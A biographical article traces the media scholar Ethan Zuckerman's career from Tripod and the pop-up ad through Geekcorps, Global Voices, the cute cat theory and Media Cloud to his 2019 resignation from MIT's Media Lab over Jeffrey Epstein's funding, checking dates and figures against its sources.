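# Ethan Zuckerman: a professional biography

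## Williams College, Tripod and Geekcorps, 1993–2004

Ethan Zuckerman (born 1973) is an American media scholar who has built online media and studied how people use them throughout his career. In the 1990s he helped build Tripod, an early web company. He later co-founded Geekcorps, which sent technical volunteers to developing countries, and Global Voices, an international community of bloggers. He directed the Center for Civic Media at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 2011, then moved in 2020 to the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where he founded the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure. In December 2026 he was still at Amherst and was due to move to McGill University in Montreal in 2027.

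Zuckerman earned a bachelor's degree in philosophy in 1993 from Williams College in Williamstown, Massachusetts. He then spent a year at the University of Ghana on a Fulbright grant, studying African music. *'GeekCorps' Being Assembled* (Colenso, 2000) reports that he also worked with the National Theatre in Accra and learned the drumming styles of the Ewe people. During a strike at the university, he spent a lot of time in its library, where he noticed few books newer than 1957, the year of Ghana's independence. He told Dewan (2000), in *A Techie Volunteer Corps*, that an internet connection could have more than doubled the collection.

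### Tripod

In 1994 Zuckerman dropped out of graduate school and joined friends in Williamstown who were building Tripod. Bo Peabody and Dick Sabot, a development economist, founded the company, and Sabot chaired it. On his website's *About Me* page, Zuckerman recalls becoming the "tech guy" because nobody else on the team knew HTML. Better programmers soon overtook him, and he moved through business development, legal work and customer service to research and development.

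Tripod began in 1992 as a plan for an online platform for college students, according to The History of the Web. The first version of its website offered "tools for life", a set of articles and services for people in their twenties, but attracted few users. The team then let users publish their own home pages for free, without having to run a server, and many people joined.

Tripod struggled to make money. Zuckerman says in *I created the original pop-up ad and I'm sorry*, Quartz's reprint of his 2014 essay for The Atlantic, that the company tried dozens of revenue models in five years and printed a new business plan for each. It tried subscriptions, a cut of the mutual funds that readers bought on its advice, a magazine bundled with textbooks, and T-shirts. Investors funded the version based on advertising.

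By the time he left, about 15 million people a day were looking at Tripod pages, according to Zuckerman (2004), in *Tripod, and the very early days of blogging?*. They were little help, he writes on his website, "if they didn't buy anything or click on ads". (The 15 million is hard to square with reports from early 1998, which gave 100 million page views a month, or a little over three million a day. Either the site grew several times over in eighteen months or the later figure is loose.)

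Tripod's income was low because advertisers pay more to reach someone searching for a new car, who is about to spend money, than someone who came to read a stranger's home page and has to get past the ad. Some of Tripod's users earned it nothing, and most of them came from four countries. Malaysia was one of the four because supporters of the opposition politician Anwar Ibrahim were publishing on Tripod, which could not find a way to earn advertising money from them. The staff discussed cutting such countries off and decided against it.

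Tripod responded by promising advertisers better targeting. In 1997 Zuckerman was arguing that its users were worth more than the average web user, because he could run algorithms over their home pages and match ads to their interests. He says this pitch got the company acquired, and reporting from the time supports him. Internet News' *Lycos Buys Tripod in $58 Million Deal* reports that Lycos, a search engine company, cited more targeted advertising among its reasons for the purchase, along with an audience aged 18 to 34 and about 4,000 new members a day.

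Zuckerman's website wrongly gives 1999 as the year Lycos bought Tripod. *Lycos Acquires Tripod in $58 Million Deal* (Harmon, 1998) reported the sale on 3 February 1998, at $58 million in Lycos stock, and Zuckerman's own 2004 blog post gives the same year and price. The error probably comes from confusing the sale with his own departure in the summer of 1999. Harmon calculated the price as $38.67 for each of 1.5 million members, though Tech Monitor counted only about one million members, and 56 staff.

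### The pop-up advertisement

Advertisers on Tripod could not know what content their banner ads would appear beside. A major car company complained after discovering that it had bought an ad on a page celebrating anal sex. Tripod needed a way to keep selling ads associated with users' pages without placing them on the pages, where they might look like endorsements.

Zuckerman's solution, in late 1996 or early 1997, was to put the ad in a separate browser window, taller than it was wide, along with some navigation tools. He wrote the code that launched the window and ran the ad inside it. He thought this was more polite than putting an ad in the middle of somebody's home page.

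Zuckerman's claims about his part in inventing the pop-up ad vary. On his website he accepts that pop-ups are "at least in part" his fault but will not claim to have invented them. He disowns the later refinements altogether: windows that open in cascades, push themselves to the front, or bring up a new ad every few minutes. In an August 2014 radio interview carried by WUWM (2014), he apologised to the nation and the world for "my role in inventing the pop-up ad". The Quartz headline goes further than either statement. The website's version is the safest, since he describes only what he did at Tripod and offers no evidence that nobody else had made one earlier.

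### "The Internet's Original Sin"

Zuckerman's 2014 apology took up a few lines of "The Internet's Original Sin", an essay he wrote while at MIT. Building on a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, he argued that companies came to spy on web users because the industry had chosen advertising as its default way to fund itself.

Advertising was the easiest model for a new web company to set up, and the easiest to explain to investors. A start-up could hand its ad sales to a network and concentrate on gathering an audience. But most online ads are worth very little. Zuckerman's example in the essay, as Quartz reprinted it, is Facebook, which in one quarter of 2014 made a profit of just under 60 cents per user, each of whom had spent about 60 hours on the site. He concludes that an hour of attention was worth a penny to Facebook's advertisers. (The penny is Facebook's profit. On the revenue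 figure he quotes, $2.91 billion from 1.32 billion users, it took in nearer four cents an hour, which is still very little.)

Companies with weak ad income therefore depend on what Cegłowski calls "investor storytime", raising money by telling investors how rich the ads will one day make them. A convincing founder has to explain why these ads will beat Facebook's, and the explanation is always that the company will have more data about the people who see them. Companies are therefore under pressure to collect data whether or not targeting works. Poor results even help, because the founder can tell investors a new story about how the ads will improve. Zuckerman himself had told one of these stories in 1997, about Tripod's home pages.

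He adds that advertising rewards pages that attract clicks over pages that people think about, and favours a few giant sites because advertisers want large audiences. Personalised content, which websites offer users in return for tracking them, may expose people mainly to opinions like their own. In 2014 he mostly proposed that websites charge their users. He admired Pinboard, Cegłowski's bookmarking service, which took a small one-off fee from each user, and he hoped that payments of a fraction of a cent might become practical. His later work on digital public infrastructure (online spaces and tools built for civic purposes, not for profit) went well beyond this proposal.

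The essay caused "quite a stir in the media industry", according to Digiday's *Is advertising really the Web’s ‘original sin’?*. The journalist Scott Rosenberg largely agreed with it, and in *20 years is plenty* (Rosenberg 2014) he urged readers to stop waiting for online ads to mature. Digital Tonto's blog post *What’s wrong with the internet* was more critical. It found the apology unconvincing, argued that somebody else would have invented the pop-up, and said the advertising culture thrives "because we prefer things that way".

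The point about pop-ups is true but does little to weaken the essay, which concerns a business model and hardly touches on personal guilt. The point about preference is serious, and Zuckerman himself had supplied much of the evidence for it. He conceded that charging for home pages in 1995 would have excluded most of Tripod's users, since few of those outside rich countries had credit cards, and that free services had opened the web to the young and the poor. Tripod had also tried the alternatives without success. In his defense, users never faced a clear choice between paying and being watched. Investors' money kept free services running whether or not ads covered the costs, and users could not see the profiles that companies were compiling on them.

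Tripod's later history also supports him a little. Lycos was sold for $12.5 billion in 2000 and for $95 million in 2004, and by then some analysts thought its main value lay in the 170,000 paying users of Tripod and a sister service, Angelfire. Those users made up a real business, but they were very few compared with Tripod's former audience.

### Geekcorps

Zuckerman financed the launch of Geekcorps, which he conceived as a Peace Corps for technical people, with the proceeds from his Lycos shares. He had been unable to sell them for a year and had watched the ticker each morning expecting a crash, but the price rose sevenfold. His co-founder, Elisa Korentayer, had been both an investment banker and a poverty relief worker, and supplied the economic expertise he lacked. The first year's budget was $350,000, most of it from Zuckerman and people he knew from Tripod.

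Sources disagree about when Geekcorps began. Zuckerman's website gives 1999, while an older biography in his own words, on P2P Foundation's *Ethan Zuckerman*, gives early 2000. The idea dates from 1999 and the organisation from 2000. In PBS's *Interview with Ethan Zuckerman*, he places the first conversations in late 1999, and Daily Post's *Geeks in Ghana*, a reprint of a 2001 magazine feature, puts the founding in February 2000.

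Joho the Blog's *[PT] Ethan Zuckerman* (2004) recorded a slide in which he argued that a country needs geeks to benefit from the internet, that Africa has few of them, and that "geeks beget geeks", because people learn the trade by working beside someone who knows it. He concluded that the cheapest way to help was to fly a geek in. He started with Ghana because he knew the country and because its government had relaxed its control of telecommunications enough for small internet businesses to start.

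Geekcorps chose its first six volunteers from about 200 applicants and sent them to Accra in September 2000 for three months. Later groups stayed for four months. By August 2001 more than 700 people had offered to volunteer and only 20 had gone, according to VOA's *US Volunteers Work to Reduce Global Internet Gap* (2001). Applicants needed more than technical skill. In *Training Digital Divide Warriors*, Harkins, who was the organisation's director of training, describes her model recruit as someone who had spent his spare time turning old computers into servers for churches and community groups.

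Volunteers spent about a week and a half at the headquarters in North Adams, Massachusetts, learning how to teach adults, work in another culture and lower their expectations. Harkins found the last of these the most important, and mentions the unrealistic hope that the host company would be on the NASDAQ stock exchange by the end of the visit. Training continued for five more days in Accra and included a scavenger hunt across the city with incomplete directions. None of the training covered programming.

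In Ghana, Geekcorps looked for small firms that could benefit from advice and whose managers agreed to donate time or equipment to their own communities in return. Volunteers received housing and $500 a month, when local salaries averaged $120, according to Modern Ghana's *Geekcorps exports tech expertise, brings web access to Ghana*.

The best-documented placement is that of Dan DiNicolo, a Canadian trainer who arrived in September 2001 at Intercom Data Networks (IDN), an internet provider in Accra, to secure its networks and prepare junior staff for an engineering exam. Landlines in Ghana were slow and unreliable, so IDN sold access by radio, but many customers could not afford the receiving equipment. DiNicolo proposed building it from locally available parts. He and IDN's engineers produced a single box, running the free operating system Linux, that cost nearly 75% less than the alternatives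 sold in Accra. It went on the market in early 2002, after he had gone home, and IDN's high-speed subscribers rose by 30%. Schneider got these figures from the company and reports them in *Linux WiFi Router brings in Subscribers for Ghana's Largest ISP*, but gives no starting number, so it is unclear how many subscribers IDN gained.

Other placements were more ordinary. Jean MacDonald, a web designer from Oregon, taught web design three afternoons a week to nearly all of a software firm's 13 staff, including the receptionist and the managing director. Scott Ryan, a consultant, helped a couple cut a long list of business ideas down to one or two. He came home with what he called a "65 percent perception of success".

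Geekcorps soon ran short of money. Zuckerman had counted on internet entrepreneurs as donors, but the market collapsed within months of the founding. He told PBS that he should have gone to foundations and governments from the start. In August 2001 Geekcorps merged with the International Executive Service Corps (IESC), a nonprofit that had been sending business volunteers abroad for almost forty years. Zuckerman (2004) writes in *Alas, not an April Fool’s post* that Geekcorps merged because it was out of money, and that IESC saved it from closing. IESC found funding for work in Rwanda, Mongolia and Armenia and helped win grants for large programmes in Senegal and Mali.

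The merger changed who funded Geekcorps and, in time, who made its decisions. Rozek (2004), in *As I See It*, found that Geekcorps relied on project money from agencies such as USAID, the American government's aid agency. In Mali, which had more than 150 community radio stations, it was designing a wireless network so that stations could share programmes. Rozek also wrote that Geekcorps had begun by trying to install internet connections and turned to teaching skills only when that failed. This seems wrong, at least for Ghana, because Dewan described a member of the first group setting out to help a software company teach its workers programming.

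IESC left Geekcorps largely alone for two years, then moved much of the decision-making to its own headquarters. Zuckerman found it hard to give up the choice of projects, and on 1 April 2004 he left for a research post at the Berkman Center, Harvard's centre for the study of the internet and society. By his count, Geekcorps volunteers had worked on more than a hundred projects in a dozen countries.

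It is harder to establish whether the skills stayed behind, because none of the accounts of Ghanaian firms follows one for more than a few months after its volunteer left. The strongest case for a lasting effect is the Ghana Internet Exchange, a facility where the country's internet providers pass traffic directly to one another. Jessica Mitchell went out for three months to help start it and stayed a year, largely because the providers did not trust each other. It was due to open in October 2005, after she had gone home, and Zuckerman (2005) gives her much of the credit in *Geekcorps pride*. A commenter on that post, signing as a civil servant at Ghana's communications ministry, objected that a deputy minister had drafted the plan, asked Geekcorps for help and found the exchange rent-free premises. The two accounts agree on Mitchell's part but differ on whether Geekcorps started the project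 or lent a capable person to one that Ghanaians had already begun. The second version is closer to Zuckerman's stated aim of being a resource for people with plans of their own.

The same post has better evidence about what became of the volunteers, two of whom, Tomas Krag and Ian Howard, were by then writing a book on wireless networking in the developing world. Readers of Zuckerman's blog argued over whether foreign volunteers were worth their airfares, and one who thought them crucial in Mali wondered if Ghana could already do without them. In *4 Reasons Why Short-Term Volunteers Are Bad for ICT4D Projects*, Wayan Vota (2012), a later director of Geekcorps, advised managers of technology projects in poor countries to refuse anyone offering to volunteer during a two-week holiday, though Geekcorps' own tours in Ghana had lasted three or four months. Zuckerman's website now describes the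 organisation as "mostly dormant".

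## Harvard's Berkman Center and Global Voices, 2003–2011

Zuckerman joined the Berkman Center in 2003 and for several months did research there while running Geekcorps. Dave Winer, a software developer and one of the first bloggers, encouraged him to start a blog. Zuckerman says blogging taught him to write, and it also got him into conferences. At TED in 2005, he blogged every talk he heard.

Years of travelling to Ghana had convinced Zuckerman that the Africa portrayed in American news was almost nothing like the one he visited. At Berkman, he looked for a way to measure what the news left out.

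### Global Attention Profiles

In April 2003, The New York Times gave less than a column on page A6 to a massacre of up to 966 civilians in the Democratic Republic of Congo, while the war in Iraq filled its front page. In *Global Attention Profiles*, Zuckerman (2003) doubted that the newspaper would have covered a massacre in France or Israel so briefly, and he wanted numbers to support that suspicion.

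He used a program to search nine news websites, including CNN, the BBC, Reuters and Google News, for the names of 183 countries and record how many stories each search returned. He then compared the counts with 21 sets of World Bank statistics, including each country's population and gross domestic product.

For each source he fitted a curve of the form stories = m × (population)ⁿ, and another with GDP in place of population. For CNN in June 2003 the exponent n for population was 0.66, so the curve predicted about 1.6 times as many stories for a country with twice the population. He measured how well each curve fitted with R², which runs from 0 (the curve explains none of the variation between countries) to 1 (all of it).

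| Source | R² with GDP | R² with population |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| The New York Times | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Google News | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Reuters | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| BBC | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Average of all nine | 0.58 | 0.47 |

GDP predicted coverage better than population did at every source except the BBC. On average, imports of goods and services predicted coverage exactly as well as GDP. Zuckerman attributed the BBC's result to its regular reporting on former British colonies, many of which have large populations and small economies. The BBC gave poor countries in Central Asia or Central America no more attention than its rivals did.

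In his clearest example, Zuckerman compared Japan with Nigeria. Both had about 130 million people. Nigeria was English-speaking, was nearer to the newsrooms, and had plenty of crime and conflict to report. But Japan, whose economy was about a hundred times larger, got seven times as many stories on average. The ratio was about two at the BBC and 16 at CNN.

War raised a country's coverage by less than Zuckerman expected. Of 29 countries with armed conflicts in 2001, 18 had more stories on CNN than predicted from their GDP, but 15 had fewer than predicted from their population. Congo had 815 stories, compared with 237 predicted from its GDP and 1,634 from its population.

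Zuckerman admitted that the counts were rough. His searches missed stories that mentioned Buenos Aires but not Argentina. For countries with ambiguous names, such as Chad and Georgia, he searched for the capital and multiplied the result by five. CNN's total for Chad was five stories, compared with 475 expected from the country's population, probably because the search for N'Djamena failed. He also warned that a correlation with GDP did not mean editors were checking countries' wealth, and he suggested studying where news organisations stationed their reporters.

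Zuckerman tested one factor at a time, so he could not separate the effect of wealth from the effects of factors correlated with it. Segev's *Visible and invisible countries* (2015) examined several factors together across 35 news sites in ten languages. GDP, foreign population and the intensity of conflict together explained more than 70% of the variation in countries' prominence. This result supports Zuckerman on wealth but gives conflict a larger role than he did.

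In April 2004 he ran the same test on blogs. *Mapping international news in the blogosphere* (Zuckerman 2004) reported results similar to those for Google News. The R² with GDP was 0.68 for blogs and 0.70 for Google News, and the R² with population was 0.43 for blogs and 0.48 for Google News. Bloggers wrote mostly about rich countries even though they had no foreign bureaus to fund or editors to please. Giving everyone the means to publish had not corrected the imbalance, so someone would have to look for the bloggers Americans were not reading.

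### Global Voices

Rebecca MacKinnon, a Mandarin speaker who had been CNN's bureau chief in Beijing, became a fellow at Berkman in 2004. Many American bloggers at the time hoped to weaken the mainstream media or to influence Howard Dean's presidential campaign. She and Zuckerman were more interested in hearing from other countries, as Zuckerman (2025) recalls in *#KeepGVStrong*. Both had been linking to foreign blogs, and their growing list of favourites became an invitation list for a meeting at Harvard in December 2004. Global Voices came out of that meeting. (Zuckerman's website gives 2005 as the founding year, while the organisation itself uses 2004.)

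The founders planned only to gather links to blogs from developing countries, but the site soon had its own authors. Volunteers who knew a country picked out what its bloggers were saying, quoted and linked to them, and added the background that outsiders needed. Part-time editors, each responsible for a region or language, oversaw the work. According to an early description preserved in Connexions' directory entry *Global Voices* (2023), the site had more than 150 active authors and translators and more than 20 of these editors.

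According to the encyclopedia article *Global Voices*, the project's first aim was to support "bridge bloggers", people who "can make a bridge between two languages, or two cultures". Bridge bloggers do more than translate, because foreign readers can miss the point of a literal translation. Chinese bloggers, for instance, posted pictures of river crabs to complain about censorship, because the Chinese for "river crab" sounds like the word for "harmonise", which was slang for "censor".

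Translation out of English began as a volunteer project called Lingua. Authors now write in dozens of languages, and their work is translated into dozens of others, including Malagasy, in which Global Voices is one of the few sources of international news. The most prolific translator, the Peruvian lawyer Gabriela García Calderón, has translated more than 12,000 stories into Spanish since 2007, according to Global Voices' *Board* page. The site still mostly published round-ups of what others had posted, but in 2012 it added The Bridge, a section for longer features, as Newsday's *Georgia's 16 years managing Global Voices* (2025) describes.

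### The Hao Wu campaign and independence

In 2006 the Chinese authorities detained Hao Wu, the site's China editor, in Beijing. His colleagues wanted to protest online at once, but decided they needed his family's permission first. MacKinnon spent a month calling his sister, Nina Wu, before she agreed.

Nina Wu then began blogging about her brother herself. She used MSN Spaces, a Microsoft service that was heavily censored in China and that Zuckerman would not have chosen for her. She knew far more about Hao than the campaigners did and wrote about him more movingly, so they began to focus on translating her posts into English and spreading them. Zuckerman later advised other campaigners, "Don't speak. Point." Hundreds of supporters put badges on their sites, and Zuckerman publicised a petition to President Hu Jintao. The authorities released Hao Wu that July, though it is hard to know whether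 the campaign hastened his release.

Global Voices operated informally, with support from Reuters, and had no formal head for almost three years. In 2008 it left Harvard and became an independent foundation under Dutch law. The new board hired Ivan Sigal, who had worked for the media development organisation Internews, as executive director. He and Georgia Popplewell, the managing director, ran it for about fifteen years, mostly on foundation grants. The Omidyar Network gave $1.2 million.

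Malka Older, a novelist who writes about information and government, succeeded Sigal in September 2024 (Global Voices, 2024). In March 2026 Global Voices (2026) listed her as executive director and Eddie Avila as managing director. In a campaign post, Global Voices (2025) claims more than 1,200 volunteer authors, 30 languages and 170 countries, but doesn't say whether its authors live in those countries or write about them.

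Despite its growth, the organisation is still not financially secure. In July 2025 it appealed for $250,000 after cuts to American foreign aid hit some of its partners and left many more charities competing for grants from the same foundations. It was still raising funds in 2026, when MacKinnon's appeal on Pledge, *Fight AI slop with Rebecca's Global Voices 2026 fundraiser* (2026), presented the site as a human alternative to AI-generated media. She and Zuckerman still sit on the board as founders.

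### The cute cat theory

Working with bloggers under repressive governments led Zuckerman to argue that dissidents were usually better off using the sites where everyone else shared pictures of cats than the special publishing tools that donors and programmers liked to build for them. He first made this argument in 2007 and developed it in a conference talk the next year. *The Cute Cat Theory Talk at ETech* (Zuckerman 2008) contains his notes for the talk.

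A government can block a human rights group's website with little public backlash, because few people read it. Blocking one page on a popular site is technically harder, so censors tend to block the whole site. People who visited the site only for cat pictures then discover that their government is censoring the web. Some of them learn to get around the block, and they can use the same methods to read the political material. The government has lost public goodwill and given the dissidents publicity.

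Zuckerman's best example is Bahrain, where in 2006 an anonymous activist used satellite images from Google Earth to compare the royal family's estates with the crowded districts nearby. The government blocked Google Earth, but bloggers taught people how to evade the block, a file of the images circulated by email, and the government gave up after about a week. In Tunisia, an activist made a film that used plane-spotters' photographs to show that the presidential jet was visiting Europe while the president stayed at home. The authorities responded by blocking all of Dailymotion, the video site that carried it.

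The Malaysian opposition's pages on Tripod, which gave Zuckerman the idea, are weaker evidence. Slee (2012), in *Ethan Zuckerman’s “Cute Cats and the Arab Spring”*, points out that Malaysia had exempted the internet from its censorship rules, so the pages may have survived because nobody tried to block them. (Zuckerman's date is also wrong. He says he noticed pages supporting the "deposed and imprisoned" Anwar Ibrahim in late 1996, but Anwar lost office in 1998.)

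The theory works better for protecting web pages than for protecting the people who write them. Egypt blocked few websites and jailed bloggers instead. Tunisia later intercepted Facebook passwords so that its security services could see who was connected to whom, and Facebook was ideal for this because so many people used it.

The cute cat theory also depends on governments blocking whole sites. A blocked company loses visitors, which gives it a reason to remove whatever the government dislikes. If it removes a single video, or hides it in one country, people who visit for cat videos notice nothing. Zuckerman saw this danger in 2008, when YouTube took down a video after Pakistan had blocked the site. In *¿Los gatos monos al rescate?* (Zuckerman 2017), the Spanish translation of a chapter he had posted in English in 2013, he fully concedes that censorship helps activists only when it is broad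 enough to cause collateral damage.

He replies that big platforms have other advantages. They are easy to use, they can withstand attacks that flood a site with false traffic, and their users already have an audience when they become activists. Kenyan bloggers who normally wrote about sport or business, for example, began documenting the violence that followed the 2007 election. These are good reasons to use a popular platform, but they replace the original argument more than they defend it, because they would hold even if a government could block the platform without harming itself.

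Zuckerman himself raised China as a harder case within months of proposing the theory. In *Cute Cat Theory* (Zuckerman 2007) he wrote that China "seems to have found its way around" it by blocking foreign sites and encouraging Chinese ones, which offered everyday entertainment in people's own language. The companies did the censoring, and staff from Beijing's 19 largest internet firms met officials every Friday to hear which subjects to suppress. He doubted that many countries could copy this, since few had as many users or programmers, or a language that made foreign sites so inconvenient. A reader objected that the method looked cheap and effective, and saw no reason why other governments wouldn't adopt it.

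By the time of the later chapter, Zuckerman thought the theory partly held even in China. After a high-speed train crashed at Wenzhou in 2011, users of weibo, the Chinese equivalents of Twitter, posted more than ten million messages about it, faster than censors could remove them. During a political scandal the next year, the authorities disabled comments for 72 hours but did not close the services, which suggests that shutting a popular site did have drawbacks for them. But users still lacked the protection the theory predicted, because officials could usually have individual posts deleted and leave the rest alone. Zuckerman accepts that what survived was mostly jokes, images and breaking news, and that people could not make a serious political argument through images such as pictures of crabs.

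Slee's main objection is that none of this needs the internet. In July 1980 the price of a pork cutlet rose from 10.20 to 18.10 zloty in a factory canteen in eastern Poland. Workers stopped their machines, foreign radio spread the news, and within two weeks 50,000 people in the region were on strike. Canteens, mosques and football grounds are also hard to close without angering people who take no interest in politics. His argument extends Zuckerman's reasoning, but it weakens Zuckerman's case that social media made the difference in Tunisia's revolution of 2010–11. Zuckerman's later account gives more weight to trade unions, lawyers and the army. It also describes exiled activists who, much like bridge bloggers, translated Facebook videos and passed them to Al Jazeera, whose broadcasts let Tunisians see the protests.

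### *Rewire*

Zuckerman had moved to MIT by the time he published *Rewire: Digital Cosmopolitans in the Age of Connection* in June 2013, but the book grew out of his Berkman work. He argues that the internet lets people hear from almost anywhere and that most of them do not use it to do so. People tend to befriend others like themselves, a habit that sociologists call homophily. Their news comes from editors with the biases he had measured in 2003, and websites that tailor content to their existing interests narrow it further. He had estimated elsewhere that 95% of the news American internet users read was published in the United States, a figure that MIT News repeats. (An American paper can of course report on Nigeria, so this measures where readers go for news better than it measures what they learn.)

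Zuckerman proposes more translation, more support for people who can explain one culture to another, and online tools that lead readers to things they did not know they wanted. Global Voices had been trying the first two for eight years, and its record is the best available test of them. Volunteers did a great deal of the work and kept doing it, but finding readers was harder. In 2025, Zuckerman said that American and European audiences had relied on the site at moments such as the Arab Spring, but he acknowledged that many of its other stories had drawn no international attention. Translating a story from Madagascar does not ensure that readers in Boston will want to read it. Of his three proposals, only the online tools address that problem, and Global Voices had tested them least.

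## MIT's Center for Civic Media and the resignation over Epstein's money, 2011–2020

Zuckerman became director of MIT's Center for Civic Media in September 2011. He had spent eight years at the Berkman Center, and his highest degree was a bachelor's. The MIT center studied and built civic media, the media and tools people use to inform their communities and take part in public life.

Zuckerman got the job because of an unusual vacancy. The Center belonged partly to MIT's Media Lab, which normally closes a research group when the professor who runs it leaves. By 2011, two of the Center's three founders had left MIT or were leaving, but the Knight Foundation, which funds journalism projects, was still paying for it. Zuckerman explains in *A personal update* that MIT therefore needed someone to lead research that was already funded.

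Zuckerman was also well placed to get the post. He wrote in *good personal news* (2011) that he had twice been a fellow at the Center, and he spent many months discussing the post because it involved writing the new grant application to Knight. The Media Lab's incoming director, Joi Ito, was a technologist and investor who, like Zuckerman, had no formal academic background. The two were close friends, and Zuckerman had brought Ito onto the board of Global Voices. MIT hired Zuckerman as a principal research scientist and did not make him a professor until July 2016. His title was then associate professor of the practice, which is for people who have made their careers outside academic research.

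### What the Knight Foundation paid for

The Center had opened in 2007 with $5 million from Knight. The foundation wanted the Media Lab's engineers, who were used to inventing things for their own sake, to base some of their work on what communities needed. In June 2011 Knight promised another $3.76 million over three years, according to Nieman Lab's *New commitment, new boss, new name* (2011). An outside review had just praised the Center's research and teaching, but noted that many projects were unfinished and recommended more emphasis on "building things".

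Zuckerman inherited several projects that suited his interest in people left out of the news. Between the Bars let prisoners blog through the post. Grassroots Mapping taught people to photograph their own neighbourhoods from the air with cheap equipment and turn the pictures into maps. He told Nieman Lab that he also wanted tools that would let supporters of a distant struggle do something more useful than turn their Twitter pictures green, as many had during the Iranian protests of 2009.

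Projects during his years there included Promise Tracker, which the Center developed with Brazilian activists who wanted to map their neighbourhoods and campaign on local problems; two open-source publishing platforms, FOLD and Deepstream; and a hackathon called Make the Breast Pump Not Suck. MIT Media Lab's *Ethan Zuckerman Appointed Associate Professor of the Practice* lists the first three among the Center's achievements but doesn't give figures for how many people used them, so it is hard to tell whether the Center got better at finishing things. Media students at MIT had to build something usable to get their degrees, which helped produce prototypes but did little to keep them running after graduation.

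### Media Cloud

Zuckerman brought the Center its longest-lived tool, Media Cloud, an open-source system that collects news stories so that researchers can measure media attention. He had been developing it at Berkman with Hal Roberts and others, and it grew out of the same question as his Global Attention Profiles of 2003. In 2011 most of the software work moved to MIT, while Berkman kept a leading role in the research.

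*Media Cloud 2.0* (Bermejo, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) describes how the current version works. It starts from a directory of news websites, which people compile and sort into collections, for example by country. Most news sites publish a feed, a machine-readable list of their latest stories. A program adjusts how often it checks each feed so that between a third and two-thirds of the list is new each time. It therefore misses few stories and does not burden the site with needless requests. A second program downloads the stories, extracts the text and adds it to a searchable index, usually within about a day.

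A researcher then enters search terms, a range of dates and a set of sources. For each day, the system returns the number of matching stories and their share of everything those sources published. The share matters because the count can rise when newspapers publish more stories overall. Researchers can download lists of links and the most frequent words, but not the articles, which are under copyright.

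The version Zuckerman's group developed at MIT could also follow the links between stories. *Media Cloud* (2021) presents this as a central feature. Unlike word counts, links help show which outlets others were reading and relying on.

Media Cloud measures what news sites publish, so a story that nobody reads counts as much as one that millions read. Bermejo and colleagues also warn that it favours the countries and topics that the team and its collaborators have studied. Only 3% of the roughly one million entries in its directory have more than 1,000 stories in the index. Such uneven coverage is awkward for a project that grew out of a complaint about neglected countries, though the team added collections for every country in 2016. By December 2025 the index held more than 1.8 billion stories, and at least 167 academic publications had cited the system.

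*The Battle for "Trayvon Martin"* (2014), by Erhardt Graeff, Matt Stempeck and Zuckerman, examines media coverage of the killing of Martin, an unarmed black teenager whom a neighbourhood watch volunteer shot in Florida in February 2012. The killing got brief local coverage and nearly disappeared from the news, then dominated it for months. The researchers combined Media Cloud's data with measures of attention on television, in newspapers and on social media to work out who had been influential at each stage.

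Zuckerman and his two co-authors found that a publicist working for Trayvon Martin's parents had helped revive the story, and that campaigners online and offline then influenced how journalists framed it, though broadcasters still had great power to bring a story to a mass audience. The study partly answers a question Zuckerman had asked when he took the job, about why one story spreads and another vanishes. It covers a single case, and the order of events can't prove that any particular campaign caused the coverage that followed. Zuckerman played a modest part in the study as its third author. The first author, Graeff, was his student.

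### Students and *Mistrust*

Zuckerman first supervised master's and doctoral students at MIT. They included Graeff, who went on to teach at Olin College, Nathan Matias, who went to Cornell, and Catherine D'Ignazio, who joined MIT's department of urban studies. Zuckerman also lists Mols Sauter, Rahul Bhargava, Matt Carroll and Laura Perovich among the people who passed through the lab and became academics, though not all were his students.

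His best-known student is Joy Buolamwini. Her master's thesis, *Gender Shades* (2017), tested programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, including products from IBM and Microsoft, and found that they were generally most accurate for lighter-skinned men and least accurate for darker-skinned women. It became one of the founding works of research on bias in face-analysis software, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which she founded, campaigned on its findings.

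Zuckerman spent much of his time at MIT writing *Mistrust*, published in January 2021. The book traces the decline of Americans' trust in their institutions from the Nixon administration through Reagan and Trump to the QAnon conspiracy movement. He argues that people who have lost faith in government, the press and large companies are often still willing to act, but no longer believe that voting or marching will achieve much. He distinguishes institutionalists, who want to repair existing organisations, from insurrectionists, who want to replace them or do without them.

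In the book, Zuckerman advises readers to look for whichever means of change still works. He names law, markets, social norms and computer code, a scheme he borrows from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. If legislators are deadlocked, for example, campaigners may still be able to change what the public finds acceptable, as the #MeToo movement did with sexual harassment. He calls the book optimistic, but anyone can use the same methods, and QAnon's followers also mistrusted institutions and organised outside them.

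### The resignation

Jeffrey Epstein was a financier who pleaded guilty in 2008 to two sex offences, one involving a minor, and served 13 months in jail. Ito met him at a conference in February 2013, began seeking his money for the Media Lab and brought him to campus three times that year.

In 2014, by Zuckerman's account, Ito asked him if he wanted to meet Epstein. Zuckerman refused and urged Ito not to meet Epstein either. They did not discuss Epstein again until 9 August 2019, a month after federal agents had arrested Epstein on sex-trafficking charges. Zuckerman had pointed Ito to newly released documents in the case, and Ito told him that the lab's ties to Epstein went much deeper than he knew. They included gifts, visits to the lab and investments in Ito's own business ventures.

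On 10 August, the day Epstein died in custody, Zuckerman told Ito that he would move his work out of the Media Lab by the end of the academic year. He did not tell his students and staff until 15 August, when Ito published an apology. Zuckerman also wrote to apologise to three women who had won the lab's Disobedience Prize for their work against sexual harassment in science. One of those notes reached *The Boston Globe*, which ran a story on 20 August, and Zuckerman published his own statement that evening, earlier than he had intended.

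Zuckerman's last day at MIT was 31 August 2020, though people often say he left in 2019. He announced his departure in August 2019 but stayed another year to teach his classes and see students through their degrees. At first he had not ruled out staying at MIT in another department. In *On me, and the Media Lab*, he said that before deciding he would need to know whether the Institute had known about Epstein and approved his gifts.

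Zuckerman resigned mainly because his group worked on social justice and including marginalised people. He wrote that "it's hard to do that work with a straight face" at a place that had violated its own values and then disguised its relationship with Epstein. He stressed that he was not resigning over any involvement of his own, and that he had no other job to go to.

A friend told Zuckerman to be clearer about how much easier leaving was for him than for others. He agreed, describing himself as "privileged enough to afford to be brave", and added a note saying that he had money in the bank and could reasonably expect to find another prestigious job.

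Matias, by then a visiting scholar at the Media Lab, announced on 21 August that he was cutting his ties too. He had learned on 15 August of Ito's business relationship with Epstein. Matias studies ways to protect women and other vulnerable people from online abuse, and wrote that he could not do that "with integrity" from the lab.

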